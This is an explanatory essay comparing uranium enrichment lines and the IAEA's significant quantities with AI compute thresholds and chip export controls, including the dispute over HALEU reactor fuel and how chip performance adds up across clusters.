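# Uranium thresholds and AI compute thresholds: enrichment lines, significant quantities and chips that can be combined

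## What is being compared: limits on uranium and limits on computing power

Governments that want to keep a dangerous technology from some people or countries, while allowing its civil uses, often set limits on one of its physical inputs. For nuclear weapons, that input is usually uranium, though it can also be plutonium. Officials control uranium more strictly when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, and inspectors count stocks in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. For artificial intelligence, the input is computing power, or "compute". Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above a certain performance, and both the United States and the European Union have written rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

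Limits on uranium and limits on computing power look alike, and writers on AI policy often argue from one to the other. But weaker chips can be networked to do the work of stronger ones, whereas collecting more low-enriched uranium does not raise its enrichment. How much this difference matters depends on which part of the nuclear industry a chip most resembles, and that may not be uranium, the usual comparison.

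### Uranium, enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, gives off energy and releases two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction keeps going. Most of the other neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by uranium-238. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface because it has less surface for its volume. Absorption falls only when the concentration of uranium-235 rises. So amount and concentration both matter, and more of one cannot always make up for too little of the other.

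Reactors can run on low concentrations of uranium-235 because water or another material slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, gives 3 to 5 percent as the normal range for reactor fuel, though the Canadian Candu design runs on natural uranium. A nuclear explosion happens too quickly to rely on slow neutrons, so a weapon needs a much higher concentration, in practice around 90 percent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is officially classed as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The upper band of LEU, usually from 5 to 20 percent, is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). A narrower usage calls material between 5 and 10 percent LEU+ and applies HALEU only to LEU above 10 percent.

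Enrichment means both the percentage of uranium-235 in uranium and the process of raising it. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so they can't easily be separated by chemical means, but uranium-238 is slightly heavier. Today's plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it in tall cylinders, called centrifuges, at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier isotope gathers near the wall and the lighter one near the centre. One pass raises the percentage only slightly, so operators connect many centrifuges in stages. The plant produces enriched uranium and a depleted remainder, known as tails.

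Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the unit as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes, with one SWU equal to one kilogram of separative work. The kilogram is a little misleading, because a SWU measures effort rather than mass. The figure depends on how much uranium the plant processes, how far it enriches the product, and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the tails. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails retain 0.25 percent uranium-235. If the tails retain only 0.20 percent, the work rises to 8.9 SWU and the feed falls to 9.4 kilograms.

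Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it is fit for an ordinary power station, which is why governments regard even civil enrichment plants as sensitive. According to the World Nuclear Association's figures, one tonne of natural uranium might yield 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. If the research fuel is enriched to close to 20 percent, each of these holds roughly 5 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant removes about 875 kilograms of uranium-238 to reach reactor fuel, another 100 or so to reach research fuel, and only about 20 more to reach weapons grade.

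### Chips, FLOP and total processing performance

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, consist of large arrays of numbers, and training and running them mostly involves multiplying these arrays. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic, such as that in a training run, and FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware does each second. Enrichment has the same two kinds of measure, with SWU for the work that a batch of uranium takes and SWU per year for the capacity of a plant.

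The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, became the common yardstick. Its peak rate is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, that is, numbers that each take up sixteen binary digits. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, round this to 990. US export officials turn the rate into a score, total processing performance (TPP), by taking the trillions of operations per second and multiplying by the bit length:

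989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying the operation rate by the bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is about the same. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, rewrote the control-list entry for AI chips to use TPP, partly to simplify the calculation.

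Analysts often measure larger totals in H100-equivalents, the total computing power divided by that of one H100. The older Nvidia A100 peaks at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so slightly more than three of them make one H100-equivalent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thinks possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of power.

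Even much smaller runs are far beyond a single chip. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and in their own costing they assume that chips achieve 30 percent of their peak rate. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about eleven weeks. The developer must therefore split the work, giving each chip part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. The links between the chips are called the interconnect, and a set of chips networked for one task is called a cluster. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting. A cluster's useful computing power therefore cannot exceed the sum of its chips' peak rates, and how close it gets depends on the interconnect, the software and how the developer divides the job.

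### Adding and upgrading

A quality threshold limits a property of each item, such as the enrichment of a batch of uranium or the performance of a chip. A quantity threshold limits a total: kilograms in a store, chips shipped to a country, FLOP/s in a cluster. The difference matters because enrichment is an average. If someone mixes *m*₁ kilograms at enrichment *x*₁ with *m*₂ kilograms at *x*₂, the mixture has enrichment

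(*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

and this can never exceed the higher of the two. A thousand tonnes of 4 percent uranium is still 4 percent uranium.

Low-enriched uranium (LEU) can, however, go back into an enrichment plant. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, calls highly enriched uranium (HEU) "direct use material" because it can be made into explosives without further enrichment. It calls LEU "indirect use material" because it needs further processing first. A holder of LEU can turn it into HEU with centrifuges, which takes separative work. Accumulating more LEU does not raise its enrichment.

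The performance of separate chips is normally added together, whereas adding enrichment percentages would make no sense. Under one US export licensing regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants calculate the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of an export item "by adding the TPP for each integrated circuit".

TPP is an odd quality threshold because it depends on the size of the chip. Cutting a bar of uranium in half doesn't change its enrichment, but if a designer splits one large processor into two smaller ones, each has half the TPP, even though the pair can do nearly the same arithmetic. A limit on TPP per chip therefore limits how much computing power comes in one package, which a designer can change. Performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic silicon, behaves more like enrichment because halving the chip leaves it unchanged. Like TPP,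 it doesn't account for how many chips a buyer can connect.

| Measure | What it describes | Two identical items together |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Share of uranium-235 | Unchanged |
| Kilograms of uranium-235 | Amount of the fissile isotope | Double |
| SWU per year | Capacity to enrich | Double |
| TPP | Peak computing rate, weighted by bit length | Double on paper, somewhat less in use |
| Performance density | TPP per square millimetre of logic silicon | Unchanged |

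Some measures combine quality and quantity. The IAEA's effective kilogram, for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Less enriched uranium still adds up, but each kilogram of uranium-235 in it counts for much less. For example, 5 kilograms of uranium-235 count as one effective kilogram in 25 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment (25 × 0.2²), but as 0.2 in 125 kilograms at 4 percent (125 × 0.04²).

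### The comparison and its critics

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest statement of the analogy in an appendix to their paper, which compares two production lines. Miners and millers turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which is then processed into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Fabrication plants turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train a model below or above some level of capability. Each line is slow, costly and open to monitoring, and each has products that are useful and dangerous. They conclude that AI policy might borrow the nuclear practice of keeping registers of who makes the controlled item, where it goes and what becomes of it. They think compute is easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the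 Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

They acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Chips give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up, and a capable model has many uses, while enriched uranium has few. The most serious limit is that a finished model is a file. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers set by training, can run it without repeating the training, and nothing in the nuclear world can be copied so easily. Belfield, who also co-led that paper, nevertheless extends the analogy to institutions. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, and a treaty under which only states with certified regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips.

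*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", above all to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. It compares enrichment to making chips, whereas Sastry and colleagues compared it to training models, so the chip itself corresponds to enriched uranium. It also compares quantities, since more compute makes a model more capable and more fissile material affects a weapon's yield. It therefore proposes licences that record each chip and its recipient, inspections of data centres, and verified scrapping of old chips. It also proposes a safeguard that would be impossible with uranium, which is to have chips check their own location and stop working in the wrong country.

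Opponents reject the comparison for reasons that have little to do with adding chips together. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is a guest commentary whose central objection concerns control of supply. The nuclear regime, on this account, is an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members hold something that nobody else can get without them. Chips do not qualify, because smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The commentary also holds that AI is too general a technology to govern like a weapon, and that its strategic value comes in degrees. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one changes its position in the world; a somewhat better AI model confers a somewhat larger advantage. (The commentary allows that superintelligence,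 if it came, might bring back an all-or-nothing effect.)

That last argument matters for thresholds because, if the value of computing power rises smoothly, a chip slightly under the line is worth nearly as much as one slightly over it, and the line is mainly an administrative convenience. The argument about supply seems weaker. It contrasts copyable knowledge with finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but in the nuclear case the capacity to enrich, which depends on engineering, has been harder to obtain than the raw materials. The World Nuclear Association notes that India, Pakistan and Iran all have small centrifuge plants. The nuclear cartel also failed to contain the technology completely, but the technology spread slowly enough that the cartel was worth having.

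*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj that also ran on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that strict control of AI chips would require monitoring the people and firms who use them. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so the essay argues that a state can police it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are a general-purpose technology. Thedavidsj, who claims expertise in AI workloads and a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and came to think that there was probably none. The essay also argues that whoever ran a strict regime would hold a great deal of power, perhaps enough to make an authoritarian government permanent. It accepts some export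 controls and some identity checks on customers.

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from any controls. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres. Limiting controls in this way addresses the fear of universal surveillance better than the point that computing is general-purpose, since customers of a large data centre may be using it for almost anything.

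### The chip as a centrifuge

In an appendix footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct their own analogy. They write that the chip is where the process happens, and data is the material that goes through it. An individual AI chip is therefore comparable to an individual centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

If that is right, the contrast between uranium and chips arises partly from comparing one industry's material with the other's machinery. Pooling uranium does not raise its enrichment, while pooling chips does increase computing power, but the capacity of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, also adds up. The World Nuclear Association puts the output of a European centrifuge at 40 to 100 separative work units (SWU) a year. A typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU for a year's fuel, which is the output of 1,400 to 3,500 such machines. The American Centrifuge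 project built machines more than 12 metres tall that each provided about 350 SWU a year, roughly as much as four to nine European ones. Russian centrifuges are less than a metre tall, yet Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs them, had 27.1 million of the world's 61.5 million SWU of yearly capacity in 2022, the largest share of any operator.

In both industries, more time can make up for less capacity. A plant with half the capacity can produce the same enriched uranium in twice the time, and a cluster with half the FLOP/s can complete the same training run by running for longer. In both, the total nominal capacity is also of little use as a measure unless the machines are properly connected, centrifuges by pipes and chips by interconnect.

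The way governments handle enrichment plants is therefore a closer precedent for limits on chips than the 20 percent line. States do restrict exports of centrifuges, but Sastry and colleagues single out total enrichment capacity because it largely determines "breakout time", the minimum time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. A limit on total capacity is in effect a quantity threshold, and a more powerful centrifuge matters only because it adds more to the total. Some AI proposals already target the connections between chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on networking, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that link only to others on an approved list.

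The old comparison is still useful after the correction, because existing chip controls do set a quality threshold on single items, much as the 20 percent line does. It can help show how well such a threshold works when the items can be combined. Three questions apply to any limit, nuclear or computing. The first is what it measures, and whether that is a property of each item or a total. The second is whether it ignores large numbers of weaker items, counts them in full or counts them in part. The third is what states and companies did once the limit was in place.

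## The 20 percent enrichment line

When US officials first settled on 20 percent, in 1954, they paired it with a limit on quantity, because their weapons laboratory had advised them that uranium below 20 percent could matter if a country had enough of it. This history gives little support to the view that 20 percent is the technical boundary between uranium that works in a weapon and uranium that does not. Generations of nuclear professionals have held that view, according to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*. It implies that a country could accumulate any amount of 19 percent uranium and be no nearer to a bomb until it enriched that uranium further.

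### A formula for each country

The question arose from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, under which the United States began to export research reactors. A research reactor is built to produce neutrons, which scientists use, for example, to make short-lived radioactive tracers for biology. Higher enrichment allows a smaller core and more neutrons for the same power, so designers wanted the highest enrichment they could get. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the country's nuclear programmes, had to decide how much enrichment it could allow without spreading nuclear weapons.

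The AEC turned to Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, quotes the answer as Lawrence Hafstad, the AEC's director of reactor development, passed it on. Uranium enriched to 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon". Above 10 percent, the AEC could still prevent a weapon "by restricting the total amount of material issued". Hafstad recommended that the United States export nothing above 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, he advised the AEC to treat uranium as having no weapons significance so long as the total in any one country stayed within a formula:

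kg of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

Here C is the enrichment written as a fraction. At 10 percent, C is 0.1, and 0.1^1.7 is about 0.02, so a country could hold 2 / 0.02, or about 100 kilograms. At 20 percent, 0.2^1.7 is about 0.065, and the limit falls to about 31 kilograms.

| Enrichment | Limit per country, kg of uranium | Uranium-235 in that amount, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 | 10 |
| 15 percent | 50 | 7.5 |
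| 20 percent | 31 | 6.2 |

The exponent determines how quickly the permitted amount of uranium falls as enrichment rises. With an exponent of 1, every country could have held the same amount of uranium-235, whatever the enrichment. Because the exponent is 1.7, doubling the enrichment cuts the permitted uranium by more than two thirds, and the permitted uranium-235 falls too. Equivalently, the kilograms held, multiplied by C^1.7, may not exceed 2. This is a weighted total in which each kilogram of less enriched uranium counts for less, much as in the IAEA's effective kilogram.

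Under the first 20 percent rule, a country could have as much uranium as it liked below 10 percent enrichment, none above 20 percent, and an amount set by a sliding limit in between. The AEC applied this limit to each country's whole stock, so a government could not get more by buying fuel for five small reactors instead of one large one. A comparable rule for chips would let a country import many weak chips or a few strong ones, with each import counted toward a running total.

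Kemp and colleagues write that the AEC set the export ceiling at 20 percent partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more. On the weapons question alone, the relevant figure in the Los Alamos advice was 10 percent.

### How the limit on quantity disappeared

The first exports under the programme followed Hafstad's recommendation, according to IPFM, but the government later dropped the quantity limit and kept the 20 percent figure. The IAEA adopted the same figure for its safeguards, under which LEU of any enrichment is indirect-use material.

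In the United States, the change came through rules against theft. In the mid-1960s the AEC organised a new study to give its domestic accounting and security requirements a technical basis. Its later security rules exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the licensing of civil nuclear sites, adopted in its own rule on protecting nuclear material 20 percent as the lowest enrichment it would consider weapons-usable.

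It is unclear why the two agencies set aside the 1954 advice, because the details are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest several reasons. Research reactors were almost the only users of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and none held enough of it to make a weapon practical. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. The AEC also took its view of safeguards from a panel of industry representatives who expected future reactors to run on plutonium. Plutonium is a much more attractive bomb material, so the extra risk from 19 percent uranium would have looked trivial by comparison. But uranium turned out to be more abundant than geologists had predicted, and the plutonium economy never developed.

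If this reconstruction is right, the exemption rested on a judgement that nobody would bring together enough material, not that the material would be useless once combined. That judgement fitted thieves much better than governments, because a thief has to break into each reactor separately, while a government already controls all the reactors on its territory and can pool their fuel without stealing it. The 1954 formula dealt with governments, since it counted by country, but the later rules dealt with thieves, and their reasons for ignoring quantity do not apply to governments.

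The reconstruction comes from people who want the rule changed. IPFM is not an independent check on it, because its co-founder, Frank von Hippel, wrote the *Science* article with four others. But they have one witness, J. Carson Mark, whose authority on the technical point is hard to dispute. Until 1973 he led the Los Alamos division that designed US nuclear weapons, and in 1984 he told Congress that uranium was weapons-usable down to 10 percent enrichment.

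While US regulators were relaxing their treatment of uranium below the line, the United States and the Soviet Union were ignoring the line in their exports. IPFM reports that during the Cold War they exported research reactors fuelled with uranium enriched to more than 90 percent to about forty states without nuclear weapons. This went against the simplest part of Hafstad's advice. The two countries did it to win and keep allies, not because they doubted the physics.

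India's first nuclear test, in 1974, revived concern about proliferation, and the 20 percent limit returned for new reactor exports. After the attacks of September 2001, fear of nuclear terrorism led the United States and Russia to begin converting reactors they had exported so that they could run on fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Designers of new reactors have since made that level their standard choice too. It is as close to 20 percent as suppliers can comfortably get, and it suits a rule that depends much more on whether enrichment reaches that line than on the quantity of uranium.

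### What the security categories count

Quantity still matters in standards for physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers and alarms at a site. These standards sort nuclear material into three categories by type and amount. Category I is material of high strategic significance, Category II moderate and Category III low. Kemp and colleagues describe the operator's objective as preventing theft for Category I and detecting it early for Category II.

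A larger stock of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent can move a site up to Category II, but no higher. A site with several tonnes of 19.75 percent uranium therefore stays in Category II, while a site with enough 20 percent uranium is in Category I. This cap mattered little while stocks of the less enriched material were small.

### The dispute over new reactor fuel

Those stocks may soon be much larger. Many designs for small reactors need HALEU, which in this dispute means uranium enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent. Some of the smallest reactors lose so many neutrons that they could not start without it. The Quad Report's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* gives figures from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security. TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor would use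 fuel enriched to an average of 18.5 percent, and Oklo's much smaller Aurora would use fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's lobbying organisation, asked the government to make more than a hundred tonnes of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. The Department of Energy then offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors that would use tonnes of it. Congress has provided $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies and another $2.72 billion to subsidise production of LEU, including HALEU. Britain has also announced subsidies.

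Kemp and colleagues reopened the question that Hafstad had answered in 1954. They accept that ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 3 to 5 percent, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6 percent, one becomes possible in principle, but a weapon would need a prohibitive amount of material. Further enrichment reduces that amount, and the world has relied on few countries being able to do it. A country that buys HALEU does not have to do this enrichment itself. Using unclassified data, Kemp and colleagues estimate that uranium becomes practical for a weapon above about 12 percent, and they conclude that just one of the planned reactors could pose a serious security problem.

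They worry most about the loss of warning. A country with ordinary reactor fuel must enrich it further before it can make a weapon, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. If HALEU needs no further enrichment, that delay disappears, and breakout time no longer depends on how many centrifuges a country has. They write that such countries "would be only days away from a bomb".

"The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium" calls for Congress to have the weapons laboratories review the risk and an independent body check the result, because the Department of Energy is paying for HALEU and can hardly judge it neutrally. On present evidence, the paper recommends restricting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. If designers keep using higher enrichments, it recommends moving security-relevant quantities of HALEU into Category I. It predicts that the lower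 limit would have only modest economic consequences for many designs. That is probably optimistic for the smallest reactors, which need HALEU to run at all and would have to pay for Category I security or be abandoned.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body with more than 10,000 members, responded in an open letter in September 2024. It pointed out that research reactors have used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. The society also objected that the authors call material weapons-usable merely because it can sustain a chain reaction, and overlook how hard it is to make a working device, which the society called highly complex and, for certain fuel types, impossible. It thought any change to the 20 percent definition should come through the IAEA, since a US redefinition would break with an international consensus and weaken cooperation.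 It considered the authors' use of old unclassified methods imprudent and deferred to the government on the technical question.

The sixty-year record is good evidence about safeguards on small stocks, but weaker evidence about reactors that would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms, which are the subject of the *Science* article. The complaint about the definition seems to misread the article, which separates the point where a chain reaction becomes possible, at about 6 percent, from the point where a weapon becomes practical, at about 12 percent. The article acknowledges technical obstacles above 12 percent but finds no convincing reason why a weapon designer could not overcome them. The disagreement over fuel types is more substantial, because a general enrichment limit ignores the form of the fuel, and some forms may be much harder to misuse than others.

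The society was also right about procedure. Kemp and colleagues asked for an independent study, but said in the same article that a key outcome should be a lower enrichment limit. A study is less useful when its conclusion is decided in advance, particularly when the secret evidence might contradict it.

The five authors replied in *Nuclear News*, the society's magazine, in November 2024. Jill Hruby, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, noted in a letter to *Science* that the original article, the rebuttal and the reply had all recommended that her agency evaluate the risk. In the letter, which NNSA (2025) republished, she did not take a side on the 12 percent figure. She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel as factors in judging proliferation risk. She wrote that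 the NNSA and its laboratories had regularly evaluated HALEU, but that most of the results were classified. She added that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

Hruby's list is incompatible with treating 20 percent as the only thing that matters, and it brings back quantity, which the AEC had limited in 1954. The list does not show that she thought HALEU was directly usable in a weapon. Quantity would be worth watching even if HALEU had to be enriched further first, because most of the separative work is already done and a large stock would shorten a country's route to weapons.

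### Putting a number on quantity again

Lyman, one of the five authors, has since proposed a threshold that leaves the 20 percent definition unchanged. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman 2025) suggests that operators should protect HALEU much as they protect Category I material once a stock contains about 20 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 200 kilograms of uranium at 10 percent enrichment, or about 101 kilograms at 19.75 percent.

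Lyman's figures are two to more than three times the 1954 limits, but they would determine how well a site must guard its material, whereas Hafstad's formula capped how much a whole country could hold. Lyman's threshold is also simpler because it counts a kilogram of uranium-235 the same at 11 percent enrichment as at 19. The exponent in Hafstad's formula gave less weight to less enriched material. For a guard force, a simple number may be worth the loss of precision. The threshold would also be easier to accept than a ban above 12 percent, because reactor designers could keep the fuel they want as long as security improved.

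A site threshold does little to constrain governments, however. A country with ten reactors, each holding slightly less than 20 kilograms of uranium-235, would have nearly 200 kilograms in total, but no site would cross the threshold. Safeguards against governments would have to count each country's total, as the AEC did.

Lyman has also examined the origins of the international rule. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (2025) presents a nearly fifty-year-old document in which the NRC commented on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content. The document dates from around the time the NRC was writing 20 percent into its own security rule. Lyman considers it further reason for concern about reactors that use HALEU, and the article calls for an urgent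 international review of them. A cable of that age can help explain how officials chose the 20 percent line, but it is weaker evidence on whether they chose correctly, which depends on technical work that remains classified.

### The position in late 2026

Hruby announced plans for the National Academies study in the last weeks of the Biden administration. IPFM expected the study to go ahead but doubted whether her successor would be as open to the question. No findings appear to have come out since.

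The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule of 26 June, would tighten the protection of Category II material at fixed sites. It states that the changes should support the use of HALEU fuel. Operators would have to provide "prompt" rather than "early" detection of theft. They would also have to keep the material in a controlled access area, delay anyone trying to steal it in bulk, and analyse their site's weaknesses.

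According to the commission, the gap exists because its requirements for Category II date from 1979 and it never added to them. After September 2001 it ordered extra security at fuel facilities holding Category I and Category III material. The only licensees with Category II quantities at the time were research and other non-power reactors, and the commission settled security improvements with each of them individually. As with the exemption of the 1960s, the regulators considered only the few small users that existed at the time.

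In its discussion of the proposal, the commission does not move HALEU to Category I, however much of it a site holds. The 20 percent line would stay, and detection would improve for material enriched below it. Existing operators who comply with today's rules would not have to change their programmes, because the commission considers that their approved security plans already meet the new objectives.

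The proposal is part of a broader revision, under a presidential order of May 2025, that would loosen many security requirements at nuclear plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns the revision as a whole but calls the provision on HALEU a "bright spot", and sees it as recognition that the material is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, more guardedly, speaks of matching protection to the "attractiveness of the material" and presents the changes largely as flexibility for licensees.

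Public comments closed on 27 July, and the rule was apparently still not final in early November. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC called a different rule, on reusing government test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations under the presidential order. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes a final rule of 3 November, which was about hearings.

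Stocks have meanwhile grown beyond anything the AEC had in mind. In May 2026, the NNSA announced that it had moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States (Salem, 2026, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*). Hafstad's formula would have allowed a country at most 100 kilograms of uranium in that range, so the shipment was at least seventeen times the old national limit. Nobody suggests that Japan meant to misuse the material, but the present 20 percent line does not prevent a country from building up such a stock, as the 1954 rule would have.

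### How much of the claim survives

People often claim that no amount of uranium enriched below 20 percent can make a nuclear weapon. This is true below about 6 percent, a range that includes the fuel of nearly all of today's power reactors. It is also true for practical purposes from 6 to 10 percent, since such uranium would not make a practical weapon according to both the Los Alamos advice of 1954 and the *Science* article.

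The claim that uranium must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon is disputed between 10 and 20 percent, and even its defenders don't fully rule out a HALEU weapon. The American Nuclear Society calls one impossible only for certain fuel types. Published reports from the US national laboratories, as Lyman summarises them, describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. The usual point in comparisons with chips is that pooling HALEU never raises its enrichment, but it is an open question whether a country with enough HALEU would need to raise it. Even Kemp and colleagues, who dispute the claim, would accept fuel enriched up to 10 or 12 percent, so the disagreement is about the upper part of the range, where most of the new reactors would operate.

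Twenty percent is therefore best understood as an administrative line, drawn with some margin for cost and convenience, in a range where both enrichment and quantity matter. The IAEA classes uranium below that line as indirect-use material, but it still counts that material and has a separate significant quantity for LEU.

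## The IAEA's significant quantity

The IAEA cannot watch every kilogram of civil nuclear material all the time, so it plans its inspections around a unit called the significant quantity (SQ). Its 2022 glossary defines an SQ as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount depends on the material.

| Material | One SQ |
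|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from the metal thorium | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes of uranium |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes of uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The two differ because an SQ also allows for material that a weapon-maker would lose while converting and shaping it.

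Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, and they report plutonium and enriched uranium by the gram. A government that takes any amount for a weapon breaks its agreement, even if the amount is far below one SQ. The SQ only determines how thoroughly inspectors check, and the glossary that defines it has no legal status.

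### How the SQ sets the pace of inspections

For each site, the IAEA sets an inspection goal with two components. Under the quantity component, inspectors must do enough work to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more between one full stocktake and the next, and that nobody at the site secretly produced or separated material fit for direct use in a weapon. Under the timeliness component, they must make regular checks during the year to rule out the sudden removal of a whole SQ.

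How often IAEA inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a government could turn it into weapon parts. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the government has already built and tested everything else it needs. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) lists these time estimates alongside the agency's detection goals.

| Starting material | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
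| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in oxides and other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors check only a sample of the items at a site, so they might miss a diversion. In 2001 the IAEA planned its samples to give either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the level of assurance it wanted. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, since somebody has to investigate each one. It also accepted longer detection times in countries where it had concluded that there was no hidden material.

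The IAEA now relies less on formulas to plan inspections. In the 1990s it found undeclared material and activities in some countries that had agreed to full inspection, and began to consider each country's nuclear industry as a whole. Since 2014 it has designed every new country plan around the routes by which that country could acquire material for a weapon. These plans still use the SQ. A route ends when the country has one SQ in metal form, and a typical target is to detect the loss of one SQ within a set time with a required probability.

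### The discount for weaker material

The IAEA therefore counts LEU, but less heavily than HEU. An SQ of LEU contains three times as much uranium-235 as an SQ of HEU, and inspectors have a year to detect its loss instead of a month. The difference in total uranium is much larger.

| Enrichment | Uranium in one SQ, kg | Uranium-235 in it, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 28 | 25 |
| 60 percent | 42 | 25 |
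| 20 percent | 125 | 25 |
| 19.75 percent | 380 | 75 |
| 10 percent | 750 | 75 |
| 5 percent | 1,500 | 75 |
| Natural, about 0.7 percent | 10,000 | about 70 |

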